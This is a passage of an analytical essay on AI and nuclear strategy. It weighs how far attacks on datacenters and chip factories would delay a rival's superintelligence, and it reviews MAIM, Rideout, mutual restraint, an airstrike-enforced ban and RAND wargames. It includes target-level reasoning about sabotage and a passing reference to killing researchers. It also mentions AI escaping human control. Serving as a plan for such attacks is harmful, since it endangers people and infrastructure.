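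But the research would slow down, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relationship holds in reverse, permanently losing 90 percent of compute would stretch a one-year explosion to five years. With the pooling in the earlier example, the explosion would take about 18 months. Replacement chips would shorten it further.

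These figures show why estimates of the delay vary so much, and they suggest that Choussat's range is reasonable. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, near the bottom of his range.

If compute limited AI research more than the AI Futures Project thinks, destroying chips would cause a longer delay. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that some advances in AI do not depend on large clusters in particular places, and doubts that sabotage would stop them.

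### Attacks on the supply of chips

Only a handful of factories make and package the most advanced AI chips. Choussat thinks that destroying them would probably cut the production of new compute by more than 90 percent for years, even if the factories' suppliers survived. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about a future in which AI and robots do much of the manufacturing. A country that lost its datacenters could quickly replace them if it still had its factories, and it could quickly rebuild the factories if it still had its robots.

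The length of the delay depends on when China attacks. Suppose the United States needs 400 units of compute for superintelligence, which the table shows it would normally have after two years. If China attacked the factories at the start, the United States would have only 130 units by then. An attack after two years would achieve nothing, because the 400 units would already be running.

China would therefore have to attack long before anyone had built a system that looked dangerous. Its leaders would have to start a war based on a forecast, and forecasts of AI progress disagree by many years. By the time it was clear that AI could threaten China's missiles, the United States would have most of the chips it needed, and China would have to bomb the datacenters themselves.

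The supply chain may also become harder to disrupt. Pimpale expects both countries to have complete domestic chip industries by about 2030. Until then, losing Taiwan's output could deprive the United States of new chips for several years, because new American factories could not yet produce enough. Some of the skills needed for efficient production might also be lost permanently.

China has depended on some of the same factories, so an attack on them would slow its own AI companies too. A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories whatever its cause, so Chinese leaders who wanted the island for other reasons might see the harm to American AI as an added benefit. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

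*AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a rival could slow construction without violence by using information operations to inflame local opposition to datacenters and the power and water projects they need. This would probably reduce the supply of new compute much less than an attack on factories would, but it would carry almost no nuclear risk.

### Dozens of sites

If a few missiles could delay superintelligence by several years, China might present the attack as a limited action and immediately offer to negotiate. An American president would then find it harder to justify a massive response. Saboteurs might cause the same delay without missiles.

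Choussat finds that a delay of several years would require hitting several dozen sites, including datacenters and parts of the supply chain. He considers this a conservative estimate. A site can contain many buildings, so the attacker might have to hit far more targets than sites.

Smaller attacks buy much less time. The largest known site has 8 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks, and the five largest have 28 percent. If compute doubled every year, a country that lost 8 percent of its compute would replace it in about six weeks, and one that lost 28 percent would need a little over four months. Spreading a large attack over a year to make it look smaller would not work, because the victim would rebuild and strengthen its defences between strikes.

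An attack large enough to cause a significant delay is therefore the kind most likely to lead to nuclear war, because it could look like an attempt to destroy the victim's nuclear forces. The maximal scenario is even more dangerous, since the attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear power month after month. Each round would give the victim another reason to escalate and make the war harder to end.

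Choussat thinks that once an attacker has decided to bomb datacenters on the victim's mainland, also attacking the supply chain adds only a little risk. That may be too optimistic, because many of the factories are in other countries and attacking them could bring more governments into the war.

### Why China would find it harder

Choussat considers an American strike on Chinese compute very difficult and a Chinese strike on American compute almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites, and its armed forces are much less able to fight far from home.

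The United States could also strike back. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If China destroyed 90 percent of American compute, the two countries would be level, but the ratio would return to ten to one if the United States then destroyed 90 percent of China's. Choussat thinks China would end up further behind than it began, partly because it relies on imported Nvidia chips and would have damaged its own supply of them.

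That reliance could fade if China learns to make enough good chips itself. The difference in military reach will probably last longer.

### Would the victim keep racing?

Choussat assumes that the victim sticks to its original schedule for building datacenters, whatever the cost. He acknowledges that investors might refuse to fund datacenters, and insurers might refuse to cover them, once a foreign power had begun bombing them. If private funding stopped and the government did not replace it, the delay could be much longer than he estimates.

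The victim's government would probably step in, since the attack would suggest that AI was vital to national security. It might spend more than the companies had planned, which would make the delay shorter than estimated. But expensive chips would have to compete with ships, missiles and air defences for wartime money and factory space. The government could also accept a deal to slow down AI development, especially if its leaders had begun to fear losing control of AI. The model can't predict which of these would happen, and the government's response could affect the delay more than the number of chips destroyed does.

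### Attacks on more than compute

The model also covers only attacks on compute and the factories that supply it, though an attacker could target electricity or AI researchers instead. Pimpale cites the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who thought that killing Iranian nuclear scientists slowed Iran's programme more than cyberattacks had. Killing AI researchers might slow software progress more directly than bombing datacenters would. But killing them would be murder on a rival's soil, and Pimpale considers it far more escalatory than hacking.

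MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that attacks on things other than AI shift the strategy from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. If China blacked out American cities, it might hope to pressure the United States into giving up its AI project rather than to make the project impossible. The delay would then depend on how much Americans were willing to suffer, and most countries under bombardment have fought on.

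In other respects, the model's assumptions favor the attacker. It assumes that a chosen share of compute is destroyed, without estimating whether the missiles would get through. It also measures only the delay in training new models, but the victim would still have its old ones. Pimpale points out that running a trained model takes much less compute than training it, so an attack may come too late to matter. Forethought adds that a company expecting an attack could copy its models and research to a safe place beforehand. If the United States already had an AI that could find Chinese launchers, a few surviving datacenters might be enough to run it.

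### When a short delay is worth having

Temporarily delaying a rival's AI development could be enough to protect a state's second strike. Pimpale argues that the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities matters more than either country's absolute capability. If China could delay US AI development by two years while continuing its own, it might narrow the gap enough to keep the United States from gaining a decisive lead.

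China could also use two years to improve its nuclear forces, for example by adding 40 to 190 warheads, depending on how fast it built them. Under the earlier decision rule, an attack that delayed superintelligence by two years might therefore avert a substantial share of the loss China feared, even though the Americans eventually built it.

But Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would take two to five years to prepare, so China would have that long to protect its forces even if it didn't attack the datacenters. Delaying the AI by two years would extend this to four to seven years. The attack is worth considering only if China could protect its forces with the extra two years but not without them.

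The war would also make the extra years less useful. China would be trying to build submarines and warheads while the United States was retaliating, and American planners would have a new reason to target China's nuclear forces. Choussat adds that an attack would confirm the victim's worst fears, so the attacker could expect less generous treatment if the victim still won. The victim would probably move its AI work to hardened sites under military control and work less on making the AI safe, so an attack meant to prevent a runaway AI could make one more likely.

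Pimpale thinks a combination of cyberattacks could delay the leading country by several months, with a much lower risk of nuclear war than a missile campaign. That might be enough time for some protective measures, such as building decoys. A missile campaign would make more sense for a state that needed several years, but it would be fighting a nuclear power during that time.

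## Proposals to threaten, forbid or withstand attacks on AI projects

A government that waited until a rival was close to superintelligence would have only poor choices left, so analysts have proposed strategies to adopt well beforehand. Some want states to threaten each other's AI projects, while others want them to protect their own or promise not to attack. A few want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, enforced by air strikes if necessary. These strategies make different assumptions about whether nuclear powers will still have a secure second strike once AI is much more capable.

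### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks proposed MAIM in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state seeking superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the result. They expect those rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, starting with spying and covert sabotage and using missiles only if milder attacks fail. A state that foresaw this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China already deter each other in this way, because each can spy on the other's AI companies and damage their work.

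They write that MAIM "does not displace MAD", or mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over a training run. The threat of sabotage is supposed to fill that gap. Sabotage could also protect nuclear deterrence. If American AI were about to find China's missile launchers, China could disable the AI before losing the launchers.

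MAIM therefore makes most sense if nuclear powers can retaliate after a first strike today but might lose that ability. If they were certain to keep it, sabotage would prevent fewer dangers, mainly a loss of control over AI and dominance short of nuclear war. If China had already lost that ability, it could do little to discourage the United States from answering sabotage with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable on purpose. They base this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. States would similarly agree not to bury or fortify their largest datacenters. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues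 also recommend putting datacenters far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They expect the standoff to last some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

An agreement not to fortify datacenters would be awkward for countries with other enemies. The United Arab Emirates is considering building datacenters underground because of Iranian attacks. If the United States did the same in Texas to protect against terrorists, China might think it was preparing to race for superintelligence.

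### Preemption instead of retaliation

A state that relies on nuclear deterrence waits for an attack and then retaliates. Under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival finished building the AI. In AI Frontiers in September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to their critics and compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They called this preemption, although most such attacks would be preventive.

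RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. He attributes the nuclear peace to secure second strikes, which meant neither superpower could gain by attacking first. MAIM would instead require both sides to stay ready to attack first.

Wildeford and Delaney compare nuclear deterrence with deterrence of AI projects in more detail. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and trace its source. The victim's own weapons will probably survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are also unlikely to launch themselves, and every government understands what would follow if it used them. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, sabotage may fail or be hard to trace, and an AI system could escape human control. Few governments yet think that building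 a large datacenter could justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. If a company expects somebody to ruin its training run, it has less reason to begin, even if it could never find out who did it. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived strains on its own assumptions. Their answer deals well with the problem of tracing an attack but not with sabotage that fails, because a threat to ruin a training run is weak if the company can restore a saved copy and continue.

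The threat of sabotage might also fail because the saboteur fears nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American policy allows a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as officials learn more about superintelligence, they will come to see a bid for it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. But the country under attack would probably be the last to accept that view, and its decision about retaliation would matter most.

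### Red lines

A red line is a point at which a state says it will act. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM can have one, because the United States could move towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, as the red line. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts say this would take months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those forecasts are wrong.

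They also deny that red lines have to be exact. Courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably", and governments can explain their intentions through regular talks. If the talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far.

Delaney thinks there may be no clear point at which even recursion begins, because AI may gradually take over research from people. China could still deter the United States without an exact threshold if the Americans knew that the risk of sabotage rose as they approached recursion. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because the Americans might not know who was responsible.

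### Watching a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China can't observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack, thinking they were for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new way of designing models and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

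Satellites can count datacenters, but Arnold thinks better algorithms could matter as much as chips. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or spread over too many laboratories. Spying creates another problem because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it. Arnold most fears that each side will attack because it expects the other to.

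Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's project is truly dangerous in one year out of 20. An intelligence agency recognises 90 percent of dangerous projects but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of harmless ones. The chance that a given alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1),

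or about 32 percent. A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor observation could cause a war, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They think MAIM would reduce the problem because states threatened with sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections. That could happen, but a company might also respond to the threat by hiding its work.

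The danger of a false alarm depends partly on whether leaders can wait for better evidence about a rival's AI. They could wait if they were confident of keeping their second strike, but if they expected to lose it within months, they would be under much more pressure to act on a report that was probably wrong.

### Weak punishment

The earliest detailed criticism came from RAND within days of the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing. If a rival sabotaged its AI project, the state would lose about as much as if it had given the project up, so it might as well try. Abecassis also thinks the punishment would not be severe enough to deter a determined state.

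Some simple algebra shows when they would be right. Let V be the value of superintelligence to the racing state, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and K the extra loss from suffering sabotage instead of giving up voluntarily. Racing is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × V > p × K.

If K is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If V is 50 and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success, K must be at least 12.5 to deter the state. In practice K would be more than zero, because a state that raced and failed would have wasted its spending and might have lost expensive chips. But K could still be small compared with what leaders hoped to gain.

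Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals threatened only the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, it might choose safer ones and keep much of the value of AI without inviting sabotage. If it fortified its datacenters and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These are good reasons to think that threats could slow a race, but weaker reasons to expect a government to stop when it thinks it is about to win.

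### Escalation

Rehman and colleagues also warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr added that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He feared that each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, and that both would be ready to start a war under conditions nobody could define.

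Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They think the race creates the danger of war, and that an agreed ladder of responses, from mild to harsh, would make that danger easier to control. They accept that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

Abandoning MAIM would not remove the motive for sabotage. But publicly preparing to attack could make a rival more fearful, and MAIM's escalation ladder would help only if both governments agreed on how serious each attack was. The strategy's value again depends on whether AI can take away a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If it cannot, MAIM might cause a nuclear crisis over a threat that states could have survived, but if it can, a state that refused to consider sabotage could be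 left defenceless.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three premises, with a probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China will then act against American AI and delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
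3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, and perhaps much longer. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay should be 42 percent, the chance that the first two premises are both true. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States then gives up racing alone. In the other 17 percent of cases, China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, which is when war would be most likely.

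The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the threat works without an attack. Delaney notes that if American leaders were sure that China would act and that they themselves would then give in, they might do better not to race, at least not openly.

He doubts the first premise mainly because of nuclear deterrence. He thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese weapon, since China can disconnect its command networks from the internet and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. If China's leaders were confident of this, they would be less likely to expect to lose power. They might still expect it for other reasons, because Delaney's definition of losing power includes the fall of the Communist Party and China's loss of great-power status.

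The table compares his estimates with two invented sets in which China is confident of its deterrent.

| | China expects to lose its power | China then delays American AI | The United States then backs down | All three happen | China acts but the United States doesn't back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | 25 percent | 17 percent |
| China less afraid | 30 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | 11 percent | 7 percent |
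| China less afraid, United States more cautious | 30 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent | 14 percent | 4 percent |

The last row assumes that American leaders would be more reluctant to risk war with a country they could not disarm. With these numbers, a secure Chinese deterrent makes MAIM less likely to restrain the United States, but it reduces the chance of a dangerous confrontation even more. Such a deterrent could also make China more willing to attempt quiet sabotage, which would raise the second probability.

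Delaney treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question from the forecast. He thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds China sharing control of the future. People who favour MAIM should want remote datacenters with imperfect computer security, so that a worried rival could use hackers instead of missiles, while people who prefer an American victory should want fortified sites and a promise of severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to fund research on verification.

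### Riding out the transition

In April 2026, RAND published Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which proposes making American AI hard to disrupt. The strategy would strengthen the AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It would neither try to win the race nor limit the pace of research. Its main aim is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many choices as possible open for later leaders.

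The name "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where a state that can ride out an attack does not have to respond at once. In the RAND podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says he and David Frelinger were thinking of the change between the 1950s and the late 1960s, when both superpowers went from fearing a surprise attack to having forces that could survive one, and crises became less intense. Frelinger says this gave leaders time and made mistakes less dangerous.

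Resilience would reduce d, which in the earlier rule for attacks on datacenters is the share of the feared loss that an attacker could avert. Suppose spare sites and stored copies of models cut d from 30 percent to 10 percent, while China's expected loss from attacking stayed at 7. If China expected to lose 30 from American success, its gain from attacking would fall from 9 to 3, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile. If it expected to lose 90, its gain would fall from 27 to 9, and an attack would still be worthwhile. Resilience could therefore deter a moderately worried rival but fail to deter one that expected AI to disarm it.

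American resilience does not protect China's missiles. Rideout would work best if China also had a secure second strike, because its leaders could then tolerate an American AI industry they could not stop. If the American effort to counter Chinese weapons included better missile defences, it might make China's leaders more afraid.

Supporters of MAIM and Rideout both appeal to the Cold War because the superpowers protected some things and left others exposed. They hid and hardened their missiles so that they could retaliate, while the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left their cities largely undefended. The same datacenter could serve different purposes depending on the software it runs. If it mostly serves customers, it resembles a city's factories, and protecting it should not alarm anyone much. If it is about to help disarm a rival, it is closer to a first-strike weapon, and protecting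 it could make the rival feel less safe.

### Mutual restraint

Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI, an arrangement he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Each country would closely watch the other's progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. It would also keep the ability to retaliate in many ways.

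Mazarr's plan depends on both countries keeping the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains the power to disarm another. He also notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no moment of defeat approaching. If he is right, both countries would give up little by promising not to attack. But if he is wrong, a government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to break its promise, and its rival would know that.

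Researchers disagree about whether restraint is rational. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that it is the rational choice for each state. But RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by sabotaging the other. Both therefore choose sabotage, although both would gain from cooperating, which produces the most economic growth. Adding the prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable.

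A secure second strike could change a country's incentive to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Suppose, with invented scores, that each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage then scores higher whatever the other country does. But suppose nuclear deterrence limits what a winner can do with its AI, so that sabotaging alone is worth only 2. A country now does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, but it still does better by sabotaging if it expects sabotage. The two would therefore need a way to reassure each other.

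RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models how rival governments might keep an agreement not to race to AGI. Each government first decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to keep the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that wants to reach AGI first will be deterred only if it expects to be caught. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is keeping the agreement, so the researchers recommend compute registers, licences and audits.

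Inspections deter less as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheat. In a simplified version, cheating gains a state g, its rival has a chance c of detecting it, and the rival can then impose a loss of s in each of the T years before AGI. The state keeps the agreement if

c × s × T > g.

Suppose g is 10, c is 50 percent and s is 4. With ten years left, the expected punishment for cheating is 20, which is more than g, but with four years left it falls to 8 and cheating becomes worthwhile.

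The RAND researchers therefore recommend arrangements that would still reward or punish states after AGI arrived. A second-strike capability that survived AGI could partly do this, because the state that had kept its promise could still threaten to retaliate against a winner that endangered its survival.

### A ban enforced by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should agree to shut down all large AI training runs indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large training runs, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons on datacenters.

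Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An international authority would monitor all powerful collections of AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone the authority did not supervise. If a country insisted on building an unmonitored datacenter, the others would first explain why the datacenter frightened them and ask the country to stop. If it refused, they would destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional bombing, even if the country threatened nuclear retaliation.

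Yudkowsky and Soares support a ban because they think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument does not depend on AI defeating nuclear deterrence, since a second strike offers no protection against that outcome. States enforcing the ban would have to stop their own companies from building superintelligence, whereas a state using MAIM could sabotage a rival while continuing its own work, at least until the rival retaliated.

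The nuclear risk worth accepting in such an attack depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose that extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, that an attack would remove 30 percent of the extinction risk, and that its other harms would be 2 percent as bad as a nuclear war. If the chance of extinction was 1 percent, an attack would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 1 percentage point. If the chance of extinction was 5 percent, the limit would be 13 points. At 95 percent, an attack would be worthwhile even if it made nuclear war certain. People who share Yudkowsky's confidence can therefore reach his conclusion by ordinary weighing of harms, but somebody who thinks the danger is small or very uncertain should reject most attacks on a nuclear power.

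Enforcers would still risk much less by bombing a datacenter in a country without nuclear weapons than one in Russia, which has a secure second strike. Neither the United States nor China could safely impose the ban on the other, so both would have to join voluntarily. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky that a treaty without the threat of force would fail. They doubt that a voluntary pause would work, because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

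### Breakwater and other games

RAND built a game called Breakwater to study when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. Supporters of MAIM and Rideout disagree on these questions. RAND had only begun playing the game when it published *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* in April 2026. The paper presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater does not yet give a firm basis for choosing between the strategies.

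Other games suggest that players who fear falling behind will consider attacking. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI.

In 2025 RAND ran six sessions of a game, Cyber Surprise, in which players acted as senior American officials. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system was rapidly repairing the weaknesses that American spies used to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, but nobody could prove that China was responsible. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access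 to Chinese networks before they lost it. They also complained that they knew little about what the system could do, or even how advanced comparable American models were.

The players' reasoning in Cyber Surprise supports the prediction that a closing window encourages sabotage, and their willingness to act on very poor information supports Arnold's warning. Players were also slow to identify attackers in another RAND game, described in *Infinite Potential*, which ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China used propaganda to exploit American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond.

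These games probably exaggerate how readily governments would attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an earlier report in the same RAND series, explains that each exercise starts with an acute crisis, so players never see the years in which a government might protect its missiles or negotiate. Players in a two-hour game also risk nothing, whereas a real president would know that a mistake could destroy American cities.
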